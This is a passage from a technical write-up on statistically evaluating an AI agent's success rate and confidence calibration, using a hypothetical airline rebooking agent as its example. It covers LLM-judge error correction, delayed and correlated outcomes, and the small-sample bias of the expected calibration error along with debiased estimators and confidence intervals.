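Here θ is the true success rate, p is the recorded rate on n judged tasks, q1 and q0 are the sensitivity and specificity, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of successes and failures in the regraded set. Judging more tasks shrinks only the first term.

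An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the hand grades and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = hand-graded success rate + λ · (judge's pass rate on the other tasks − judge's pass rate on the hand-graded tasks)

Suppose people grade 100 tasks and find 88 successes, and the judge passes 84% of those tasks and 86% of 900 others. The hand-graded tasks were slightly harder than usual, by the judge's standards. With λ = 0.6, about the best value for a judge with 5% errors, the estimate is 88 + 0.6 × 2 = 89.2%. Arawjo gives the number of hand-graded tasks that the combination is worth:

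effective number = N_lab / (1 − ρ²·(1 − N_lab/N))

where N_lab is the number of hand-graded tasks, N is the total and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the hand grades. The table applies both formulas to 100 hand-graded tasks and 900 others that only the judge has graded, for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

| Judge's error rate in each direction | Worth with the 1978 correction | Worth with prediction-powered inference |
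|---|---|---|
| 2% | 268 | 368 |
| 5% | 120 | 220 |
| 10% | 54 | 154 |
| 20% | 18 | 118 |

If the judge has a 10% error rate, the airline would do better to ignore it than to use the 1978 correction. The second column is exactly 100 higher in every row because the 1978 correction uses the hand grades only to measure the judge and discards their direct evidence about the agent. Even with unlimited judging, that correction beats hand grading alone only if the judge errs less than about 7% of the time in each direction.

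Real judges often fail to meet this standard. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to text questions, and the 1978 correction would have saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings. On questions with images, it would have saved none. A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but a judge that passed every answer would have been right about 80% of the time. Calibrating Claude Sonnet 5 would have taken four times as many human labels as grading the answers directly.

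Tests based on a judge's grades need a correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons on pass-or-fail grades in which the judge and the human graders had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81. Researchers usually call this value "almost perfect", but uncorrected tests still gave false positives about 37% of the time. Arawjo advises hand-grading at least 30 randomly chosen tasks and tuning the judge only on other tasks, since a judge tuned on the hand-graded tasks will look better than it is.

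If an agent rarely fails, even 100 regraded tasks may include only ten failures from which to estimate specificity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had three such cases for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Using a judge's error rates from another agent is risky because they can differ between agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one small model and 0.09 on answers from another. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it magnifies any error in the recorded rate more than tenfold.

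A judge's error rates can also vary with the length of the task. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges of web agents, which passed 84% to 88% of successful attempts in the shortest third but 18% to 48% in the longest. In their own simulation of four agents, using a single correction for all of them produced errors of up to 24.5 points, while combining random audits with the judge's grades kept the bias below 0.3 points. The airline should therefore regrade a random sample of its own agent's tasks, and draw a new sample when the agent changes.

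If nobody can supply reliable grades, two imperfect graders may be enough. Hanada and Futami split tasks into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group. In each group, they record how often the first grader passes a task, how often the second does and how often both do. These six rates, three per group, determine six unknowns: two error rates for each grader and the true success rate in each group. The method works only if the two groups have different success rates and the graders' mistakes are independent given the true outcome. Independence is doubtful for LLM judges built on the same model, because they may make the same mistakes.

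### Late outcomes

A customer whose rebooking failed may find out only at the airport. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) calls this delay "verification latency". If successes and failures take equally long to discover, the record is out of date but otherwise sound. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) shows that bias arises when the delay depends on the outcome.

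Failures often take longer to show up than successes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) followed coding agents' fixes for performance problems in open-source software. The median wait was 1.2 hours for an acceptance and 24.3 hours for a rejection. About 49% of acceptances and 22% of rejections came within an hour, while 6% of acceptances and 26% of rejections took more than a week. Some of the long waits came from an agent that closed its own submissions after seven days without activity. An agent with a 90% success rate and these delays would appear to have succeeded on 95% of the tasks decided within an hour and 92% of those decided within a week.

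The bias can be larger if the airline counts a task as a success whenever no failure has been reported. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time, and the airline learns of half the failures within a week. After a week, it knows of failures on 10% of the tasks, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in advertising, where a purchase that hasn't happened yet counts as no purchase.

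A simple remedy is to grade every task at the same age. With a four-week window, the airline would leave out tasks less than four weeks old, and for older ones it would count only failures that surfaced within four weeks. At 20 tasks a week, 80 tasks are always waiting to be graded, and a fault that starts today won't show up in the record for four weeks. A shorter window reveals faults sooner but misses more failures. If it misses a fifth of them, it works like a grader with a specificity of 80%, and the same correction applies.

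The right window length depends on the work. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) lists the window among the choices required in any study of what happens to agents' code after a project accepts it. The studies reviewed in *Will It Survive?* (2026) used windows of three to 90 days.

The airline could instead use recent tasks and scale up their failures. If older tasks show that half of all failures surface within a week, each failure in a week-old batch counts twice. This gives an estimate sooner, but it takes 2.25 times as many tasks to reach the same precision for the agent with the 80% success rate. It also assumes that failures still surface as quickly as they used to.

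An agent's stated confidence can't replace a missing outcome. If the airline counted a pending task with 90% confidence as 0.9 of a success, that task would add zero to the measured gap between confidence and success, whether or not it eventually succeeded. Prati and de Faria fill in pending outcomes with a model's probabilities, but only after recalibrating those probabilities on the outcomes that have arrived. Even then, the correction is only partial when the delay depends on the outcome.

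### Correlated tasks

Tasks in one customer session often share a cause of failure. If the agent misreads a booking at the start, every later task in the session may go wrong.

Suppose each session has m tasks, each outcome has variance v, and any two outcomes in a session have correlation r. The variance of the number of successes in a session is the sum of m variances and m(m−1) covariances of size rv:

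mv + m(m−1)rv = mv·(1 + (m−1)r)

If the tasks were independent, the variance would be mv, so correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m−1)r, a factor called the design effect. Dividing the number of tasks by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of sessions of m = 10 tasks with correlation r = 0.1, where the factor is 1.9. In that case, 200 tasks are about as informative as 105 independent ones.

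A test that ignores this would raise false alarms about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Ameur and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 19% of runs, while analyzing the results by repository did so in 3.5%.

To detect a 10-point gap at a stated confidence of 90%, the airline would need 131 tasks instead of 69 if the tasks came in sessions of ten. It could also grade one randomly chosen task from each of 69 sessions, which nearly halves the grading but takes about five times as many sessions. Grading more tasks per session helps only up to a point. With 20 sessions and r = 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.1 = 200, however long the sessions are.

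To estimate r, the airline can measure how much the number of failures varies between sessions. If each session has ten tasks, 10% of tasks fail and failures are independent, the number of failures per session has a variance of 0.9. An observed variance of 1.71 is 1.9 times as large, which implies r = 0.1.

The test can also allow for correlation directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as one unit. For the calibration test, this means replacing V, the sum of p(1−p), with

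V = Σ over sessions (sum of stated confidence − outcome within the session)²

This needs many sessions. *GYROval* (2026) puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups and says that with 11 to 20 groups, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate is actually 8% to 12%.

Outcomes can also be correlated across sessions, for example when an outage in the booking system makes tasks fail all afternoon. In two data streams that Prati and de Faria analysed, correlation over time multiplied the variance of a classifier's running error rate by 8.8 for electricity data and 1.04 for airline data, although the larger figure may partly reflect real changes in performance. Some sequential tests tolerate certain kinds of dependence, but a fixed-batch test must be adjusted for it.

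### What to record for each task

These corrections need information that is easy to save when a task finishes and hard to reconstruct later. The airline should keep a row for every task, including the ungraded ones, because the weights depend on all of them.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, unrounded | Calculating the gap; 99% and 100% are different forecasts |
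| When and how the airline asked for it, with the exact wording | Separating forecasts made at different points or in reply to different questions |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Keeping different agents' records apart |
| Kind of task | Detecting a change in the task mix |
| Customer session | Adjusting for correlation |
| Reason for grading, and the probability of selection | Weighting the graded tasks |
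| Outcome, and who or what graded it | Correcting for the grader's mistakes |
| Dates of completion and grading | Grading every task at the same age |

Arawjo recommends reporting an LLM judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, since changing any of them creates a new grader with unknown error rates.

The agent's version matters for the same reason. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) simulated a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers and is meant to leave out the right one at most 10% of the time. After a weaker model replaced the original, the service left out the right answer 15.4% of the time with settings based on the old model's data, and 8.9% of the time with settings based on fresh data from the new model.

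## Why the expected calibration error reads too high in small samples

The airline's twenty graded tasks gave an ECE of 12.75 points, but a perfectly calibrated agent that stated the same twenty confidences would average 11.7 points. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over repeated samples and the true value. A perfectly calibrated agent has a true calibration error of zero, so the bias here is 11.7 points, more than the 10-point gap the airline might want to find.

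### Why luck adds up instead of cancelling

Suppose an agent states ten different confidences, all close to 90%, and is perfectly calibrated at each. The airline grades ten tasks at each confidence and treats them as a group. On average, one task per group fails. But about 35% of groups have no failures, so their success rate is 10 points above the stated confidence. Another 39% have exactly one failure, and the remaining 26% have two or more, so their success rate is at least 10 points below the stated confidence.

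The ECE averages the absolute values of these differences, so groups with no failures and groups with more than one both raise it. Across samples, it averages 7.0 points. If the signs were kept, the differences would average zero, because the two kinds of group would offset each other. The ECE is zero only if all ten groups have exactly one failure, which happens about once in 13,000 samples.

A general formula follows from the sampling error, which has a standard deviation of √(c(1−c)/m) in a group of m tasks with stated confidence c. For a normal curve centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. If n tasks are split into K equal groups, m is n/K, so

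average ECE of a calibrated agent ≈ √(2/π) · √(c(1−c)) · √(K/n)

For 100 tasks, ten groups and a confidence of 90%, the formula gives 0.798 × 0.3 × 0.316, or 7.6 points, slightly above the exact figure of 7.0. For 1,000 tasks, the formula and the exact calculation both give 2.4 points. The table shows the average ECE of a calibrated agent at 90% confidence. Entries with 200 or more tasks per group come from the formula, and the rest come from exact binomial probabilities.

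| Graded tasks | 1 group | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 500 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Ten groups is realistic for an agent, since language models tend to write out only about ten different confidences on a dataset. The bias grows as the number of tasks per group falls, so it is larger when the ECE is calculated separately for each kind of task than when it is calculated for all tasks together. If every task had its own group, the outcomes of nine tasks in ten would differ from their stated confidence by 10 points and the tenth by 90. The ECE would then average 18 points however many tasks the airline graded.

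The same calculation applies to groups of unequal size. For the airline's twenty tasks, luck alone produces an average difference of 18.5 points in the group of four at 70%, 13.1 points in the group of five at 80%, and 8.6 points in both the group of eight at 90% and the group of three at 95%. The average of these, weighted by group size, is the 11.7 points above.

*V-ECE* (2026) attributes the upward bias to using the same data both to estimate the success rates and to measure their distance from the stated confidences. Its corrected estimator measures that distance on separate data.

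### The bias shrinks as the real gap grows

If the agent succeeds only 80% of the time, with the same ten groups of ten tasks, most groups have two or more failures. Their differences are positive, so dropping the signs doesn't change them. Only a group with no failures has a negative difference, −10 points, which becomes +10 in the ECE. This adds 20 points for the 10.7% of groups with no failures, so the ECE is biased upward by about 2.1 points.

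| True success rate | True calibration error | Average ECE, 100 tasks | Average ECE, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 5 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 10 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 20 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, describe this pattern with a formula for the average absolute value of a normal variable. For a group with a true gap g and sampling error σ, it is

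√(2/π)·σ·exp(−g²/(2σ²)) + g·(1 − 2Φ(−g/σ))

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. When g is zero, only the first term is left, and it is the bias derived above. When g is several times σ, the first term almost vanishes and the second is almost exactly g. A gap of 10 points therefore swamps the noise in a group of 100 tasks, where σ is 4 points, but not in a group of ten, where σ is nearly 13.

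The upward bias makes improvements look smaller than they are. Suppose the airline corrects the agent's confidence and removes the 10-point gap. With 100 tasks before and 100 after, the average ECE falls from 12.1 to 7.0, as if the correction had removed less than half of the error. Gruber and Buettner also found that when they recalibrated image classifiers, the improvement they measured depended heavily on the size of the test set, and common estimators could overstate or understate it.

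### Wide groups hide gaps

Using fewer groups reduces the noise but can make the ECE read too low. Suppose an agent states 85% confidence on half its tasks and succeeds on 95% of them, then states 95% on the other half and succeeds on 85%. Its true calibration error is 10 points. If the airline puts all these tasks in one group, the mean confidence and the true success rate are both 90%, so the ECE approaches zero as the airline grades more tasks. Hanada and Futami stress that any estimate of the true calibration error has to account for both this grouping error and sampling noise.

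Chatterjee and Barber (2026) construct a more extreme case in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. The success rate alternates between 20 points above and 20 points below the stated confidence, completing 25 cycles over the confidence range. The average squared gap is therefore 0.04, but with ten groups, the squared version of the ECE cannot exceed 0.016 even with unlimited data. In square-root terms, a 20-point error appears to be at most 12.6 points.

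The best number of groups balances the two errors, and it grows with the number of tasks. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) proves that with n tasks and K groups of equal width, the error from noise averages at most √(2K·ln 2/n) and the error from hidden gaps is at most (1+L)/K, where L is the steepest slope of the calibration curve. The sum of these limits is smallest when K grows in proportion to the cube root of n. Eight times as many tasks would justify twice as many groups and would halve the limit on the total error.

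The limits are too loose to give the actual number of groups. For 100 tasks and ten groups, the limit on the noise is 37 points, but a calibrated agent at 90% has a bias of only 7.0 points. The limits also assume that the calibration curve has no sudden jumps. Chatterjee and Barber show that if confidences can take any value in some range and the curve can have any shape, no estimator can be accurate in every case, however many tasks there are.

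In their simulations, Chatterjee and Barber compared four rules for choosing K, the number of groups: ten, √n, the cube root of n, and n/20. The n/20 rule always leaves about 20 tasks in each group, so its bias never goes away. For the calibrated agent at 90%, groups of 20 give an average ECE of 5.1 points whether there are 100 tasks or 100,000. Ten groups missed much of the error when the calibration curve rose and fell many times. The other two rules eventually came close to the true value, but they needed more data for more complicated curves. On real classifiers of product reviews, ten groups worked well for two models and gave inconsistent results for two others.

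The airline can avoid most of this trade-off if its agent states only a few different confidence values. With one group for each value, grouping can't hide any gap in the calibration curve, so noise is the only source of bias. The airline might still merge values that the agent rarely uses, which reduces the noise but could hide a difference in calibration between them.

### Groups of equal width or equal size

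Equal-width groups each cover the same range of confidence, such as 80% to 90% or 90% to 100%, while equal-size groups each contain the same number of tasks. If an agent's confidences are all above 90%, every task falls into just one of ten equal-width groups, but equal-size groups can still separate tasks at 92% from tasks at 99%.

In simulations based on image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues consistently found less bias with equal-size groups. However, they averaged the squared differences and then took the square root, which gives small groups more influence than they have in the ordinary ECE. For a calibrated agent, a group of n_b tasks has an average squared difference of c(1−c)/n_b and a weight of n_b/n. Multiplying these cancels n_b, so every occupied group adds c(1−c)/n, regardless of its size. Groups at lower confidences add more because their outcomes are less predictable.

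Suppose a calibrated agent states 95% confidence on 92 tasks and 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% on two tasks each. If the tasks are sorted into ten equal-width confidence groups, only five groups contain any tasks, and four of those contain only two. The table compares this grouping with five groups of 20 tasks each.

| Version of the ECE for a calibrated agent | Equal width | Equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, square root of the average | 9.2 | 5.5 |
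| Ordinary ECE, average | 3.8 | 4.0 |

With the ordinary ECE, equal-size groups do slightly worse because they split identical statements of 95% among several groups, which adds noise but no information about the calibration curve. The advice to use them therefore suits classifiers with finely graded scores better than agents that repeat a few round numbers.

### Simulations with a known error

Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias on simulated classifiers. They used the outputs of ten real image classifiers, covering four designs and three sets of images. For each one, they fitted a smooth distribution to its confidences and a smooth curve to its success rates. Together these define a simulated classifier whose true calibration error can be calculated. They drew 1,000 samples from it at each sample size, calculated the ECE of each sample, and compared the average with the true value.

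A simulation of a perfectly calibrated classifier with realistic confidences isolates the bias. Across a million samples of 200 predictions each, sorted into the usual 15 equal-width groups, the ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that the squared version of the ECE averages about K/(6n) for a calibrated model with K groups and n predictions, if its confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The 6 is there because c(1−c), the variance of an outcome predicted with confidence c, averages 1/6 over that range. For 15 groups and 200 predictions, the formula gives 0.0125, or about 11 points after taking the square root. The classifier in the simulation had a smaller bias because most of its confidences were close to 100%, where outcomes vary less. With 5,000 predictions and the same 15 groups, the square root is 2.2 points,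 and Roelofs and colleagues found that the ECE of a calibrated model could still be off by 2 points at that size.

The bias also depends on how the confidences are distributed, which makes it hard to correct for by eye. Roelofs and colleagues found that with 200 predictions, an ECE of 12 points could mean a true error of 5 or 8 points, depending on the distribution.

They also tried using the ECE as a test, flagging a model as miscalibrated when its ECE was higher than a calibrated model would produce in 95% of samples. With fewer than 500 predictions, the test reliably detected only errors larger than 10 points, and detecting a 2-point error took more than 10,000 predictions. By the sample-size formula, comparing total successes with total confidence would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point error with about 120 predictions and a 2-point error with about 3,000. This comparison has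 an advantage here because the simulated models were overconfident at every confidence level, so no gaps cancelled.

Bias in the ECE can also lead to choosing the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the success rate of its group. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises, and temperature scaling makes all the confidences more or less extreme by a single factor. For each of the ten classifiers, they checked whether the method with the lowest ECE also had the lowest true calibration error. With the standard ECE, it did in 3 of the 10 cases, about as often as if the method had been picked at random.

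Their alternative gave the correct choice 7 times in 10. It uses equal-size groups and increases their number as long as the success rate never falls from one group to the next. With little data, noise soon causes such a fall, so the method stops at a few large groups. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) used it for all its measurements of language models.

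Ten classifiers are a small basis for comparing 3 with 7. The "true" errors also came from fitted curves that always rise with confidence, as the alternative also assumes. For perfectly calibrated models, where four groups or fewer would be best, the alternative tends to choose too many groups and is still biased upwards.

### A more accurate agent can look better calibrated

The factor √(c(1−c)) in the bias formula is largest at a confidence of 50% and shrinks as confidence approaches 100%, so the bias is smaller for an agent that usually succeeds than for one that often fails. For example, with 100 graded tasks in ten groups, a perfectly calibrated agent that states confidences close to 95% has an average ECE of 6.0 points, while one that states confidences close to 70% has an average ECE of 11.2 points. If the first agent became overconfident and succeeded only 88% of the time, its average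 ECE would rise to 9.8 points. It would still look better calibrated than the second agent, even though the second is perfectly calibrated.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem when they compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. In one family of models, after they had rescaled the confidences, the ECE followed a nearly straight line when plotted against the classification error rate, but whether it rose or fell with the error rate depended on the number of groups. The same models could therefore support the conclusion that more accurate models are better calibrated or that they are worse calibrated.

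A formula for the squared ECE explains the reversal. In a group of n_b predictions, the bias is the variance of (confidence − outcome) divided by n_b. This variance is smaller for accurate models because their outcomes vary less and their confidence tends to be higher on the predictions they get right. Adding groups increases the bias for every model, but most for inaccurate ones.

The bias can matter even in very large samples. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 images split into 100 equal-size groups. With that setup, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy could average up to 1.6 percentage points of ECE, according to the formula for the ordinary ECE. Two of the models they compared had ECEs of 1.0 and 1.7 points, so the 0.7-point difference between them is hard to interpret.

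If the airline replaces its agent with one that succeeds more often, the new agent's ECE will tend to be lower even if its calibration is no better. Using the same number of tasks and groups for both agents does not remove this effect.

### How much the ECE varies between samples

Bias is an error in the average, and any single ECE also differs from that average by luck. For a calibrated agent, the absolute difference in each of K equal groups has a variance of (1−2/π)·c(1−c)·K/n. Averaging over K groups divides this by K, so the standard deviation of the ECE is

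√(1−2/π) · √(c(1−c)/n)

and the number of groups drops out. This agrees with the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues, in which the variance fell as the sample grew but showed no clear relation to the number of groups.

For the calibrated agent at 90% with 100 tasks in ten groups, the expected calibration error has an exact standard deviation of 2.0 points. An error bar of one standard deviation either side of the average would run from 5 to 9 points, and even one three times as wide would exclude the true value of zero. Averaging repeated measurements would estimate that average more precisely but would not bring it closer to zero.

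The spread also makes it hard to tell a calibrated agent from an overconfident one. An overconfident agent with a 5-point gap has an average ECE of 8.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If the airline graded 100 tasks from each agent, the calibrated agent's ECE would be at least as high as the overconfident agent's about a third of the time.

ECE can vary widely between runs on a small sample. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) put 47 trick questions to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, three times each. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, the mean ECE was 0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.049 across the runs. They warn that this result cannot be distinguished from the 0.044 they measured without reasoning.

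The ECE values themselves are doubtful, because the same row of results puts average confidence 33.6 points above average accuracy, which is incompatible with an ECE of 5 points. The ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the average gap, since dropping the signs of the differences can't reduce their total. (For the airline's twenty tasks, the ECE was 12.75 and the average gap was 9.25.) The study is therefore better evidence of how much an ECE can vary on 47 questions than of how well calibrated the model is.

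In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) measured how sample size affects the ECE. They used 771 sentences that test for gender stereotypes and compared DeepSeek-8B's confidence in its choice of pronoun with human judgments. For each of five sample sizes, they drew 100 random subsets and calculated the ECE of each.

| Sentences | Mean ECE | Reported standard deviation | Adjusted standard deviation |
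|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 25.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 24.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 24.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The mean expected calibration error is only 2.3 points higher with 50 sentences than with 500. The theory predicts a small bias for a model this badly calibrated. With 50 sentences, the random spread in the estimate is larger than the bias, whereas for a calibrated agent the bias is several times the spread.

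Sabir and colleagues drew each subset without replacement, so the reported standard deviations are too low for planning a new study. Two subsets of 500 from the same 771 sentences must share at least 229, so their ECEs will be more alike than those of two independent samples. Subsets of all 771 sentences would be identical and have no spread, although a fresh set of 771 would typically shift the ECE by about a point. The last column of the table adjusts for this by dividing by √((771−n)/770), which is exact for simple averages and approximate for the ECE. The adjusted figures fall roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as sampling error should.

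## Estimates, intervals and tests for a fixed batch of tasks

Some estimators remove most of the plain ECE's upward bias, and tests avoid the bias by comparing the data with what a calibrated agent would produce. Which of these suits the airline depends on how many tasks it has graded and on whether its agent repeats a few round numbers, such as 80%, 90% and 95%, or states many different confidences.

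### Subtracting the noise

Suppose m tasks share a stated confidence c. Their true success rate is a and their observed rate is s. Over repeated samples, the squared difference between c and s averages

(c − a)² + a(1−a)/m

The first term is the squared gap and the second is noise. The airline can estimate the noise from the same tasks and subtract it:

debiased squared gap = (c − s)² − s(1−s)/(m−1)

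The airline's agent stated 90% on eight tasks and succeeded on six. The squared difference is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the estimated noise is 0.75 × 0.25/7 = 0.0268, so the estimated squared gap is 0.0225 − 0.0268 = −0.0043. The estimate can be negative, although a true squared gap can't, because it averages zero for a calibrated agent and so must fall below zero in some samples. The negative value means the observed difference of 15 points is no larger than chance would typically produce. Weighting all four of the airline's groups by size gives −0.018, so the best estimate of the squared error from these twenty tasks is zero. With 80 successes in 100 tasks at 90%, the same formula gives 0.0100 − 0.0016 = 0.0084, whose square root is 9.2 points.

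Another version of the formula still works when the confidences within a group differ slightly. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, calculate the error on each task, outcome minus confidence, and multiply the errors of every pair of different tasks in the group. Because chance affects each task independently, these products average to the squared gap, with no noise added. The plain version is biased only because it also multiplies each task's error by itself. For the eight tasks at 90%, both unbiased versions give −0.0043.

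Without the correction, a miscalibrated agent can score better than a calibrated one. With ten confidence values close to 90% and ten graded tasks at each, a calibrated agent's squared ECE averages 0.0090, all of it noise. An underconfident agent that succeeds 95% of the time averages 0.0073, with 0.0025 from the gap and 0.0048 from noise. Its noise is lower because outcomes vary less at a 95% success rate than at 90%. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *T-Cal* that this reversal can occur even in very large batches if the number of groups grows fast enough with the number of tasks.

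Subtracting the noise corrects the average but doesn't reduce the spread. For a calibrated agent with K equal groups, the standard deviation of the debiased squared error is about

√(2K) · c(1−c)/n

With ten groups at 90%, an estimate one standard deviation above zero corresponds to an error of 4.5 points with 200 tasks, 2.0 points with 1,000 and 0.9 points with 5,000. The estimate is therefore of little use for measuring errors of a few points until the airline has about 1,000 graded tasks. Reporting negative values as zero and taking square roots also brings back a little upward bias.

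### Choosing groups so that success rises with confidence

Roelofs and colleagues' method keeps increasing the number of equal-size groups as long as the success rate never falls from one group to the next. This is awkward for an agent that repeats round numbers. Splitting the airline's twenty tasks into two groups of ten would mean putting one of the eight tasks at 90% in the lower group, and the result could depend on which one.

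A version that suits such agents starts with one group for each confidence value and merges neighbouring groups wherever the success rate falls as confidence rises. The airline's agent succeeded on 75% of its tasks at 70% confidence and on 60% at 80% confidence, so these nine tasks become one group with a mean confidence of 75.6% and a success rate of 66.7%. The rates now rise from 66.7% to 75% to 100%, and the ECE falls from 12.75 to 10.75.

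This version still counts the remaining noise as miscalibration. And if the agent is truly less reliable when it says 95% than when it says 90%, merging averages the two rates.

### Fitting the curve on one part and scoring it on another

To use the estimator in *V-ECE*, the airline would split its tasks into five parts, fit a calibration curve to four of them and score the fifth, then repeat this until every part had been scored once. The score for a task depends on where the fitted curve lies:

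- if the curve is below the stated confidence, the score is confidence − outcome;
- if the curve is above it, the score is outcome − confidence.

The score averages the size of the gap when the curve is on the correct side and minus that size when it is on the wrong side, so mistakes in the curve can only lower the average. For a calibrated agent, the score averages zero whatever the curve looks like, because the scored tasks were not used to fit it.

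The choice of curve matters when data are scarce. Suppose the agent states ten different confidences, all close to 90%, but succeeds 80% of the time, and the airline has ten graded tasks at each confidence. If the airline fits a separate rate for each confidence, it has only eight tasks to fit each one. All eight succeed 17% of the time, which puts the fitted rate above the stated confidence when the true rate is below it. As a result, the estimate averages 6.6 points, while the true error is about 10. If the airline instead fits one overall rate to 80 tasks, the curve is almost always on the correct side and the estimate averages 9.8 points. The plain ECE averages 12.1 points.

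No estimator of the absolute gap is unbiased at every true success rate. With n tasks at a single confidence, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in the true rate, because the probability of each possible set of outcomes is a polynomial in that rate. The absolute gap is not a polynomial, because it has a sharp corner where the gap is zero.

*V-ECE* compared estimators using the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers on real datasets. It fitted a calibration curve to each classifier and drew new outcomes from that curve, so the true error was known. Each test set had between 947 and 9,632 predictions.

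| Estimator | What it estimates | Median estimate as a share of the truth | Samples in which it was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ECE, 15 equal-width groups | Absolute gap | 133% | 88% |
| Plain ECE, 15 equal-size groups | Absolute gap | 121% | 75% |
| Groups merged so that success rates rise | Absolute gap | 140% | 93% |
| V-ECE | Absolute gap | 84% | 27% |
| Noise subtracted, 15 equal-width groups | Squared gap | 97% | 45% |

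For the squared gap, the new estimator typically recovered less than half of the true value, because estimating that gap requires the curve's exact height, not just the correct side. The paper's main text ranks it ahead of subtracting the noise, but the detailed results show no significant difference. For the absolute gap, a simple three-parameter curve did at least as well as the default, which sums hundreds of small decision trees and took nearly 500 times as long to compute. Most of these classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median error of 1.2 points, and none had fewer than 900 test predictions. With a few hundred tasks, the airline should use the simplest curve it can justify.

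The same method can total overconfidence and underconfidence separately. This is useful to the airline because overconfidence leads it to skip checks it needs, while underconfidence only wastes a reviewer's time.

### Intervals that behave near zero

An interval for the calibration error is harder to construct than one for a success rate, because the noise behaves differently when the agent is calibrated. If the observed difference in a group is the true gap g plus a sampling error e, its square is

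g² + 2ge + e²

For 100 tasks at a stated 90% and a true rate of 80%, g is 0.1 and e is typically 0.04, so the middle term is typically 0.008 and the last term 0.0016. If the agent is calibrated, the middle term is zero, and the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. An interval that assumes one of these rates is wrong when the other applies.

Sun and colleagues treat calibrated and miscalibrated models separately. They build an interval of positive values from the rule for miscalibrated models, and include zero if the debiased estimate is below the largest value a calibrated model could plausibly produce. They then take square roots of the endpoints to express the interval in percentage points. In simulations with 100 predictions, their 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

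Bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less often when it was small. The bootstrap treats the observed success rates as the true ones. For a calibrated agent with ten groups of ten tasks at 90%, those rates typically differ from 90% by 9.5 points, so the bootstrap simulates an agent that is miscalibrated by that much. Sun and colleagues compared intervals for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, whose debiased error was 4.5 points. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0 to 11.3 points, which suggests miscalibration, while theirs ran from 0 to 8.3.

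They also asked four language models to state their confidence on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. The plain ECE with 20 groups was 37.3 points for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.9 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.0 for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2 for Qwen-3-14B. Only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. The other three results are weak evidence of good calibration, because 100 questions are too few to rule out large errors. By the formula for two-class models, with confidences from 50% to 100% and groups 5 points wide, a 90% interval from 100 predictions excludes zero only if the debiased estimate is above about 10 points. With 1,000 predictions and groups 2 points wide, the estimate must be above about 4 points.

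The method assumes that confidences are spread over the whole range, so that every group contains tasks. If an agent only states confidences of 80%, 90% or 95%, most groups are empty and the noise is about a third of what the formula assumes, so the interval would include zero too often.

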